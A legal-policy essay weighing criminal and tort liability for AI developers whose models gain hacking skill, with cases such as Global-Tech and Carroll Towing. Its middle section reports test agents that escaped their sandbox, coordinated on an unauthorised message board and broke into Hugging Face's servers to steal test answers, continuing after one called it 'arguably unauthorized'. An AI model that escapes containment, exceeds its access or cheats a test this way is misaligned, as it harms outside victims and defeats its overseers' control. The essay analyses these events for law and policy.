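Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the rules' vague wording will make them harder to follow, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Other scientists complained that researchers can't tell in advance whether an experiment would break the rules. Officials suspended 40 projects in 2025 that are still suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies had 120 days, until late November, to issue detailed guidance.

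In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Williams-Jones supports the move away from intention. He values the idea of dual use because it directs attention to who could have noticed a risk and what they could have done about it. But he warns that officials can use the idea to impose broad restrictions without careful analysis. Critics of the new policy make a similar objection.

### Where the answers part

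Most of these rules concern images or germs, so the table below shows each one as if a legislature had copied it to cover hacking skill. The column on frontier laws shows existing duties.

| Case | Ban on tools designed for crime | Ban modelled on the EU's | State frontier laws | General purpose criterion | Ban on work that "seeks or achieves" the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Neither expected nor tested for | Lawful | Unlawful if the skill was foreseeable and safeguards were missing | Duties if the developer and model are large enough | Lawful | Unlawful once the skill appears |
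| 2. Forecast, confirmed, sensible precautions | Lawful | Probably lawful | Same | Lawful | Unlawful |
| 3. Forecast, confirmed, cheap precautions left out | Lawful | Unlawful | Same | Probably lawful | Unlawful |
| 4. Trained for defenders, obtained by an attacker | Lawful if the ban exempts authorised testing | Lawful if the developer controlled access well | Same | Lawful | Unlawful |
| 5. Trained for attackers and sold to them | Unlawful | Unlawful | Same | Unlawful | Unlawful |

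The developer in case 3 benefits most from a rule about design, since it can truthfully say that it built a programming assistant. A ban like the EU's removes that excuse without making the developer in case 4 a wrongdoer merely because it trained for the skill. That seems the fairest of the five results.

The EU's approach would be harder to apply to hacking, though. A filter can often recognise a nude image, and the image itself is the abuse, but an exploit is the same whoever requested it. The safeguards would have to rely mostly on checking customers, which would turn away some honest people who can't prove who they are. The developer in case 2 might also fail to meet the EU's standard, because the precautions it took, those available at modest cost, may fall short of the state of the art.

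A rule for AI copied from the biology policy would be far too broad. Few people need a more infectious virus, so a government can refuse to fund work on one without much loss. A ban on any work that gives an AI model hacking skill would rule out most of the best coding assistants.

The frontier laws treat all five developers alike if they are large enough. This is reasonable for a duty to test and report, because the state needs to know about a dangerous capability however it arose. But it would be a poor basis for punishment, because the law would treat a company that sold to defenders the same as one that sold to criminals.

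These rules are hardest to apply to the developer in case 1. Under a ban like the EU's, its release is unlawful only if the hacking skill was reasonably foreseeable, and a company that ran no tests will say it didn't know about the skill.

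## What the developer knew, and what it chose not to find out

Where liability depends on what a developer knew, the law seems to favour developers that did less to find out. A company that never tests its model can truthfully tell a court that it didn't know the model could hack, but it loses that excuse if it runs tests and they show that the model can.

### How a test changes the developer's position

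Suppose the developers in cases 1 and 3 release equally dangerous models. Before testing, a developer knows only that its model might be able to hack. The developer in case 3 has a test report describing what its model can do, and a prosecutor can show a jury who received it and when. If the company then leaves out cheap precautions, the prosecutor can argue that it consciously disregarded the risk, which is recklessness. The developer in case 1 created the same danger but was negligent at most. An executive who understands this difference might decide not to test.

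A developer's ignorance is a weaker defense against a claim for compensation, because an injured patient can argue that a reasonable developer would have tested. Ignorance matters mainly for crimes, punitive damages, and the bills, discussed later, that would make a developer's liability depend on fault.

Testing also lets a developer reduce the danger and document that it did. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) advise companies that test models with reduced safety controls to record the risks they assessed, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision. The three lawyers think such a record can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. The developer in case 2, which acted on its test results, therefore has fairly little to fear from them.

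But a company has to decide whether to test before it knows what it will have to do about the results. If it suspects that the only real remedy will be to delay a product for months, it has a strong reason not to test, and that is when the public most needs it to test.

### A duty to test

Legislators can respond by penalising developers that fail to test for dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so a developer that skips the evaluation breaks the law whether or not it suspected a danger. The American frontier laws rely more on the companies' own published frameworks. In the podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier complains that model evaluation is too discretionary and depends on the companies' goodwill.

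A duty to test removes the incentive to avoid testing only if the penalty for skipping the test is about as large as the losses a developer could face from knowing the result. The $1 million that Illinois can seek for a first violation is small next to the cost of postponing a major release. The duty also has to specify how thorough the testing must be. If testers leave a model's refusals switched on, they may learn only that it declines to hack, and if they give it only an hour, they may miss what it could do in a day. A duty that applies only to the largest developers would probably not cover the company in case 1.

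### Wilful blindness

Courts dealt with deliberate ignorance long before AI. A drug courier who takes care not to look inside the suitcase usually can't escape conviction by saying he didn't know what it held.

The leading modern American case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), is a civil dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a fryer made by its French competitor SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. He found no problem, and Pentalpha sold the fryers to companies that resold them in the United States. SEB did have an American patent, but Pentalpha was liable for inducing those companies to infringe it only if Pentalpha knew that their sales were infringing.

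The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness was enough if the defendant subjectively believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both conditions. Its chief executive held many American patents and knew that a fryer made for sale abroad would usually carry no American patent markings, and the company had not told the lawyer that it had copied the fryer. The Court distinguished this from recklessness, in which a person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented alone, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover it.

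The developer in case 1 would pass this test, because it never suspected that its model could hack. It would fail if its engineers had predicted the skill and an executive had cancelled the tests so that nobody would have to report it. It would also fail if it had hired outside testers and given them a weakened version of the model without telling them, which is very close to what Pentalpha did to its lawyer. A developer that never got round to testing is harder to classify, since a court might not regard an omission as a deliberate action. The Model Penal Code's version is stricter here, because it doesn't require deliberate action.

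So the doctrine works well against a developer that suspected something, but it doesn't cover one that never thought to suspect. It also works better for capabilities than for the harm they lead to, because a developer can check whether a model can write exploits but not whether a criminal will one day use them against a hospital. And the doctrine establishes only knowledge, which isn't enough to make a developer an accomplice.

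Lawyers expect the doctrine to matter for companies that use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that a court may distinguish between an organisation that deliberately avoids asking how its agents achieve their goals and one whose agents do something unexpected.

### Ford, a dog owner and Uber

Prosecutors have sometimes tried to punish people for consciously running a risk that ended in a death. Just Security discusses three examples that show how much depends on the kind of warning the defendant had.

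Juries don't give reasons, so the jurors who acquitted Ford over the Pinto may have doubted how much its executives knew, or may have thought that carmakers ordinarily take such risks. Either way, evidence that a company knew of a flaw and considered the cost of fixing it doesn't guarantee a conviction.

Marjorie Knoller received much more specific warnings. She and her husband kept two large Presa Canario dogs in a San Francisco apartment building, and the dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway. People had told Knoller that the dogs had killed livestock, and had advised her to muzzle and train them. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 incidents, and she admitted she wasn't strong enough to hold them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter.

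The judges then disagreed about what she had to know to be guilty of murder. The trial judge ordered a new trial on that charge because he thought murder required knowing that death was highly probable. The appeal court thought that consciously disregarding a risk of serious injury was enough. The California Supreme Court chose a standard between the two, which requires a defendant to be aware that her conduct endangers another person's life but not to expect a death. Her knowledge was far simpler to prove than a car company's, because the prosecution had dozens of incidents involving the same two dogs and a single owner who knew about them.

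In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors saw "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. They charged the backup driver, after investigators found that she had been distracted by a streaming device. No court ruled on Uber's conduct, so the decision shows only what prosecutors thought they could prove. It is easier to show a jury that a driver was watching a screen than to prove that engineers foresaw this kind of crash and disregarded the risk. When a company makes a person responsible for stopping its machine, that person may bear most of the criminal risk.

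For an AI developer, a general forecast that models may become good at hacking is more like the evidence against Ford, while repeated reports that its own model has gotten out of its test environment are more like the evidence against Knoller.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The main test was ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from high-risk hacking, to estimate the most they could do. It had also made the models less likely to refuse such work. The models ran in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, apart from a service for installing software.

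The agents got out, worked out that the AI company Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to get them. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

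No one at OpenAI told the agents to do this. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but the agents carried on. No human had read that sentence at the time, and neither American nor English law clearly treats a model's reasoning as something its owner knows.

What people at the company knew is a longer story, which comes mostly from Axios and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

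- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the board. The staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the affected system, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the incident didn't know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating.
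- On 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.
- On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate. It says that it made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

The last point is in dispute. California's attorney general says OpenAI claims it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

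Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests and found that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Cohen and colleagues report that the company blamed a "misconfiguration" that had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the company had told the models they had no internet access. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions. Meta also disclosed that a model had hacked real systems during testing.

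Anthropic's search illustrates the testing problem. If the company had left its old records alone, two of the victims might never have found out about the intrusions. By looking, it gave three potential claimants the evidence they would need to sue. Salib says developers have no duty to disclose such incidents. Illinois's reporting duty, once it takes effect, may not cover an intrusion that injures nobody.

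None of the five cases quite matches these events, because there was no outside attacker and, for OpenAI's main research model, no release. OpenAI did not intend the harm, but it was deliberately measuring the skill, which rules out the excuse available in case 1. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* remarks that "We had no idea it could do that" would be a curious thing to say about an experiment designed to find out. These events also complicate the case for testing, since the test itself did the damage. A law that requires developers to test for hacking skill therefore also has to require them to contain the test.

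### Whether OpenAI was reckless

Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could plausibly argue recklessness. OpenAI took a very capable model, told it to exploit software, deliberately removed its safeguards and left it with a restricted connection to the outside. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped. The Attorney General adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How strongly that number supports a claim of recklessness depends on when the company learned of each incident, because an incident discovered in a later review couldn't have warned anyone in June.

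Above the Law, though scathing about much else in the affair, doesn't think the test looked like a crime. Taking the brakes off a car to run a crash test isn't criminal, and developers routinely remove a model's guardrails to measure its hacking skill. OpenAI had also tried to keep the models contained. It would have learned less about the danger if it had tested only with the models' refusals switched on, so reducing the safeguards was close to the opposite of wilful blindness. OpenAI used the results to decide what protection its products needed, which is a good reason to take some risk.

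The crash-test comparison justifies removing the refusals, but it doesn't settle whether the test was contained well enough. Salib says the comparison works only if we imagine that the cars knew they were being tested, set up a secret message board and committed crimes to cheat. A company that expected anything like that would want much stronger containment. OpenAI says it tightened its controls after the attack "at the cost of research velocity". If it could have done so in June, avoiding slower research is a weak justification for exposing other companies to a serious risk.

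A prosecutor would find it harder to identify a person who was reckless. The team in May, the staff on call in June and the leaders in July each had part of the picture. A court could pool employees' knowledge, as in the Bank of New England case, and find that OpenAI restarted the tests knowing its agents had repeatedly escaped. But that wouldn't show that any one person was reckless. OpenAI says the people who restarted the tests didn't know what the agents had been doing and fixed the faults they did know about, which doesn't look like disregard. Internal messages could contradict the company's account.

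On the public evidence, negligence seems much easier to prove than recklessness. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A careful company would probably have made sure that a report of agents escaping in May reached whoever was deciding about tests in July. If the same thing happens again at OpenAI, the argument for recklessness will be far stronger, because everyone there now knows about the risk.

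### What computer-crime law requires

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to steal test answers, that would almost certainly have been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute. The table shows the states of mind that the Act's main offences require.

| Offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | None |
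| Fraud | Knowing access without authorisation | Intent to defraud |
| Sending harmful code | None, but he must knowingly send the code | Intentional damage |
| Damaging a computer recklessly | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness |
| Causing damage and loss | Intentional access without authorisation | None |

Cohen and colleagues rest much of their argument on the recklessness offence, which covers someone who *intentionally* gets into a computer and is reckless about the damage he does there. The statute doesn't include recklessness about whether one's software will get into a computer at all, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended any access to Hugging Face.

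*United States v. Morris* (1991) shows the difference. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers across the early internet. He wanted to expose weak security without disrupting anything, but the program multiplied far faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. The appeal court upheld his conviction, holding that the prosecution had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. Cohen and colleagues cite the case because the program, like OpenAI's agents, did its damage without further direction. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI was trying to keep its models out of them. *Morris* would be a strong precedent against a developer that released a hacking agent onto the internet and did not expect it to do so much damage.

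A prosecutor could try to fill the gap by treating the agents' conduct as the company's own. Above the Law points out that the models were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems, and mentions scholars who argue that the law should judge a system's intent by how it functions. No court has accepted this for AI. The closest civil ruling concerns Perplexity, an AI company whose browser used customers' passwords to shop for them on Amazon. A judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, now suspended during an appeal, without asking whether a human had directed each visit. But Amazon had expressly told Perplexity to stop, so Perplexity knew what its software was doing.

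Alston & Bird distinguish three situations. If a user orders an agent to hack, the agent is his tool. If he gives a capable agent a vague goal, a court would have to decide whether he could foresee the break-in clearly enough to have knowingly taken part in it. If the agent does something nobody could have anticipated, criminal intent is very hard to prove, unless the operator had ignored earlier warnings or disabled safety controls. OpenAI is somewhere between the last two. It gave precise instructions, but it had switched off some controls and received warnings.

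President Trump ordered the Justice Department in June 2026 to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove. British prosecutors would have similar trouble, because the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act also requires intent to secure unauthorised access. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real harm should be a crime. The firm also expects the next developer in this position to find it harder to say that it could not have foreseen the consequences.

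A new offence of recklessly letting an AI system break into other people's computers would close the gap without covering developers who test carefully. It would have to apply to untested models too, or a developer could still gain by staying ignorant.

### The lawsuits over the attack

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue AI systems. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without authorisation, not damages. Hugging Face isn't a party, and LASST claims the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The case could fail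 on that point before a judge considers what OpenAI knew.

LASST is using California's unfair competition law to enforce the state's hacking statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused them to be accessed. The word "caused" helps LASST because OpenAI clearly set the agents running, but "knowingly" is harder to prove. OpenAI knew that it was running agents with hacking skill, and some of its staff knew that agents had reached the internet. OpenAI says it didn't know that they had entered Hugging Face until the attack was over. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST accuses the company of knowing that hundreds of agents were running amok.

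The complaint also invokes a California law, in force since 1 January 2026, under which a developer can't defend itself by arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". This stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which the company can still deny. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". News outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

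California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and under the same unfair competition law. He is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. His claims concern unsafe testing and misleading promises about safety, so he doesn't need to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers.

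In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a group of state attorneys general also called on OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the breach until it can show it can run them safely. That demand is reasonable if it leads to better containment, but it would be a bad result if developers concluded that it was safer not to measure hacking skill at all.

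OpenAI's spokesman said Bonta's suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair complaint about how the state chose its defendant, but it is awkward in a case about foreseeability, because OpenAI could have planned for a problem that every lab has identified.

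## Liability that does not ask about the mind

An injured patient seeking compensation from the developer usually doesn't have to prove what anyone at the company knew or wanted, because carelessness is enough and strict liability doesn't require even that. So it shouldn't matter that nobody intended the capability. But developers can still argue that nobody could have foreseen it, and their state of mind matters when a court or regulator decides how much they must pay.

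### What the patient has to prove

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists five elements of a negligence claim in American courts: duty, breach, factual causation, proximate causation and injury. Suppose the hospital's patients in case 3 sue the developer, which left out a cheap safeguard.

The patients must first persuade a judge that the developer owed them a duty to take care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. But courts sometimes make exceptions for businesses whose customers do the harm. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether buyers have driving licences. If a court made a similar exception for AI developers, the patients would lose before a jury heard about the safeguard.

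The patients must then show a breach, meaning that a reasonable developer would have included the safeguard. For factual causation, they must show that the safeguard would have prevented their injuries. Showing that the attacker used the model isn't enough, because he might have got round the safeguard or used another company's model.

Proximate causation limits liability to injuries of the same general kind as the risk that made the developer's conduct careless. A patient whose ventilator fails during the attack clearly meets this test, but a visitor who trips on the stairs because the lifts have stopped might not. Finally, the patients must have suffered an injury that the law recognises. Physical injury is the easiest to claim for, while courts often refuse claims for purely financial losses.

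### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save it. Hand had to decide whether the owner was careless to leave the barge unattended.

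Hand reasoned that the owner was negligent if the burden *B* of taking precautions was less than the probability *P* that the barge would break loose multiplied by the size *L* of the resulting loss, or *B* < *P* × *L*. The harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly moving barges, so he thought it fair to expect a man aboard during working hours.

In the earlier example of a model with 300 million users, a safeguard would prevent three serious injuries a year. If an average injury costs $2 million, the safeguard would save $6 million a year. A developer would be negligent to leave it out if the safeguard cost $1 million a year, as it might in case 3, but not if it cost $40 million a year, mostly from blocking honest users. In case 2, any further precaution might likewise cost more than the injuries it would prevent.

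The formula has no term for what the developer wanted or whether it noticed the risk. Some scholars dislike it because it treats injuries as a cost to set against savings. Abungu cites Gregory Keating, who thinks tort law should make people avoid physical harm as far as reasonably possible. Juries rarely work with the formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

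### Foreseeing a harm or a kind of harm

A company can take account of a risk only if it could have known about it beforehand, so the developer in case 1 will say that it could not have foreseen its model's hacking skill. Some scholars think this is a serious obstacle. According to Abungu, Yavar Bathaee has argued that if the people who built a system can't predict what it will do, we can hardly expect a "reasonable person" to.

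A developer's liability for negligence depends partly on how precisely it had to foresee the harm. To find a breach, American courts generally don't require anyone to have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both are equally negligent because they created the same risks. For proximate causation, juries look more closely at what actually happened, and a claim can fail if the type of injury was unforeseeable or the injury resulted from a bizarre chain of events.

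Judges disagree most about duty. In *Palsgraf* (1928), a railway guard dislodged a passenger's package, which turned out to contain fireworks. The explosion injured a woman standing some way off. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to her from the guard's act. Courts in some states have since stopped considering foreseeability when they decide whether a duty exists, while others examine the facts of each case closely.

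Abungu gives the example of an AI agent that schedules operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, so that the patient dies. In a state where judges look closely at the facts when deciding on duty, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular scheduling error, and a judge might dismiss the case before trial. Abungu wants judges in these states to treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable. A jury would then decide, under the existing rules on breach and proximate causation, whether the developer had been careful and whether the injury was too remote.

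His reason is that developers chose to make their systems unpredictable. They could have used simpler models that people can understand, but preferred greater accuracy. They also decided how much to let the systems do unsupervised. So he thinks it would be unfair to let them use that unpredictability as a defense in court. He answers the objection that the whole industry builds models this way by saying that courts have often found an industry's customs careless.

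Like Hilbert's theory of layered intention, this argument shows that developers made choices, but not that a particular developer was careless. The simpler models Abungu mentions can't do what people want from a modern assistant, so the choice was largely whether to build such an assistant. Abungu's rule works better as a way to get cases to a jury than as a theory of fault. Almost anything a model does wrong would count as misuse, misalignment or malfunction, so the parties would mainly dispute breach.

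Developers will find it hard to deny that hacking was foreseeable, even without Abungu's reform. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts now tend to excuse a defendant for someone else's misuse only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and that AI companies have themselves warned about serious misuse. Foreseeability would be much harder to establish for an ability that no expert had predicted in any model. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable when they simply think liability would be unfair, so courts in different states may disagree about the same facts.

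### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Many legal scholars think negligence suits AI badly and would replace it, at least partly, with a stricter rule. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends negligence for general-purpose models. He imagines one model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes email so efficient that a criminal can send malicious software to far more people. Strict liability for all misuse would make the developers of both models pay, a result he thinks virtually no court would accept.

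His main reason is that developers receive only part of the benefit their models create, so if they had to pay for all the harm, they would be too cautious. Suppose people ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine, and a few use the answer to hurt themselves. A developer that had to pay for every such injury would train the model to refuse these questions, even from the many people who need an answer. Under negligence, it would pay only if it was wrong to let the model answer.

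One could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could identify them. He compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws in simple code. The models differ in how much risk they create, and so in how good a reason the developer needs for releasing them. To decide which are abnormally dangerous, a court would have to weigh those reasons against the risks, as it does in a negligence case.

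Negligence also covers harm from models that nobody has sold. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court recognised a duty to protect stored anthrax from thieves who might kill with it. If the attacker in case 4 stole the model, the patients could cite this precedent to argue that the developer should have guarded it better.

Ramakrishnan admits that victims may struggle to find evidence of carelessness. He suggests that if a model clearly malfunctions, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, a jury should be allowed to infer that the developer was negligent. This inference might help the patients if the model had knowingly assisted an attack on a hospital. It would help them less if the attacker had posed as the hospital's own security tester, because a sensible person might have been fooled too.

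### Weil's case for strict liability

*Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Weil, compares building frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law makes people who blast or keep tigers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, because care doesn't make these activities safe.

Weil thinks courts in negligence cases ask too narrow a question. If a man hits someone with his SUV, a court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Yet a developer could follow every best practice and still release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, because nobody knows how to make such models reliably safe. The responsible course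 is therefore sometimes to delay the release.

Kevin Frazier has argued that it is too early to rely on existing tort law because the norms of AI are still developing. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) is a reply to him. Frazier's objection is a bigger problem for negligence than for strict liability, because strict liability doesn't require anyone to decide what a careful developer would have done.

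Weil's argument matters most for capabilities that nobody expected. In a July 2026 paper, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes about failures that come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In his view, a court can't find a developer negligent for such failures, because the developer had no reasonable precaution to take.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model may be careless. In an English case about a woman struck by a cricket ball, one judge said that if cricket can't be played on a ground without substantial risk, it shouldn't be played there. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The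 developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks a jury would punish a company that said it had released a dangerous model because it couldn't make the model safer.

He is probably right about flagrant cases. But he accepts that judges sometimes dismiss claims that an activity was too dangerous to carry on at all, and a jury would find it hard to weigh everything a popular model does for its users. So Weil's concern is still reasonable for a useful model that poses a moderate danger.

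Weil proposes that governments address the problem of lost benefits by subsidising the benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, and leave developers to pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy wouldn't change whether a developer allows a particular answer. However large the subsidy, the developer would still save money by having its model refuse questions about medicines. Only a subsidy for answering such questions would help, and he doubts that any government could run one.

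This seems a strong reply about how models behave, but it doesn't settle who should bear the loss in case 2. Under negligence, the patients would probably bear it, although they may never have used the model. Under Weil's rule, the developer would pay and could pass the cost on to its customers.

American courts would have to change existing law to adopt Weil's rule for the five cases. Even strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities requires a foreseeable risk. Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the activity must be uncommon and create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". Weil thinks that training frontier models is clearly uncommon, because it takes so much computing power, while Ramakrishnan expects many more developers to have dangerous models soon. The requirement that the risk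 remain when "all actors" take care is a bigger obstacle, because an attacker who breaks into a hospital is not taking care. For the same reason, courts have generally refused to hold gun sellers strictly liable for shootings. Weil's comparison with the tiger fits the break-in at Hugging Face better, because the agents escaped without any criminal's help.

Weil also argues that negligence claimants will struggle to prove causation. If the developer's fault was failing to run a test, the claimant must show that the test would have led the developer to do something that prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is wrong because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

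In Ramakrishnan's view, strict liability could also make evidence harder to find. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't keep records of what people do with them, so victims may be unable to prove that its model was involved. That difficulty is a reason to publish under strict liability, but under negligence the developer also has to consider that a court may find publishing careless.

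### Harm too large to pay for

Neither rule works well if the harm would cost more than the developer owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company worth $5 billion whose model could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The company can choose among three sets of safety measures. The last column of the table assumes strict liability, under which the company counts a catastrophe as a $5 billion loss because it can't lose more than it owns.

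| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer's total cost is lowest with the basic measures, at $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced measures and $205 million for the comprehensive ones.

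Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a reason to do more, because a careful developer could escape liability. This is true if courts accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, since the developer would then spend $50 million and expect to pay nothing else. But the comprehensive measures would cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and reduce the expected harm by $800 million, so a court that applied the Hand formula would require them. The developer would then do better to take the basic measures and risk bankruptcy than to spend $200 million to escape liability. So in this example, negligence improves on strict liability only if courts require less care than the formula implies. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability isn't enough and that governments need to regulate developers before harm occurs.

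Weil would instead let courts award extra damages when a small harm shows that the developer had risked a catastrophe. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and also for the risk that a similar system might one day do something far worse. Weil admits that this works only if such small harms are much more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 of them for each catastrophe, the extra damages can cover a harm 1,000 times larger than any insurer would pay for. If there are only ten, the damages probably can't deter the worst risks. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened.

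### Programs without intentions

Another difficulty is that the harmful act may be the program's own. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin note that much of the law holds people liable for harm only if they had a certain state of mind. AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do, so companies that use them might escape liability.

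Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards to the people who design, deploy and use the programs. A court could require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Under American law, a public figure who sues for libel must prove that the writer knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and nobody can prove this about a chatbot that invents a scandal. Ayres and Balkin would compare the chatbot to a badly designed product and ask what its makers did to reduce the risk, for example by filtering its answers. For copyright, they would protect an AI company that had taken enough reasonable steps to prevent infringement.

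Requiring reasonable care would solve the problem for compensation. The presumption about intention is riskier, because a court might presume that the developer in case 2 intended the patients' injuries if it could foresee that someone would misuse its model, even though it had taken sensible precautions. In a criminal case, the presumption would lead courts to treat a careful developer much like one that sells to attackers. English judges rejected a similar approach to murder when they limited intention to results the defendant foresaw as virtually certain.

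Ayres and Balkin say that the libel rule protects human liberty, and that we can't discourage a program from speaking freely. But we can discourage its developer, as Ramakrishnan's example about medicines shows, and that is a reason to prefer reasonable care to strict liability even for programs that have no liberty to protect.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

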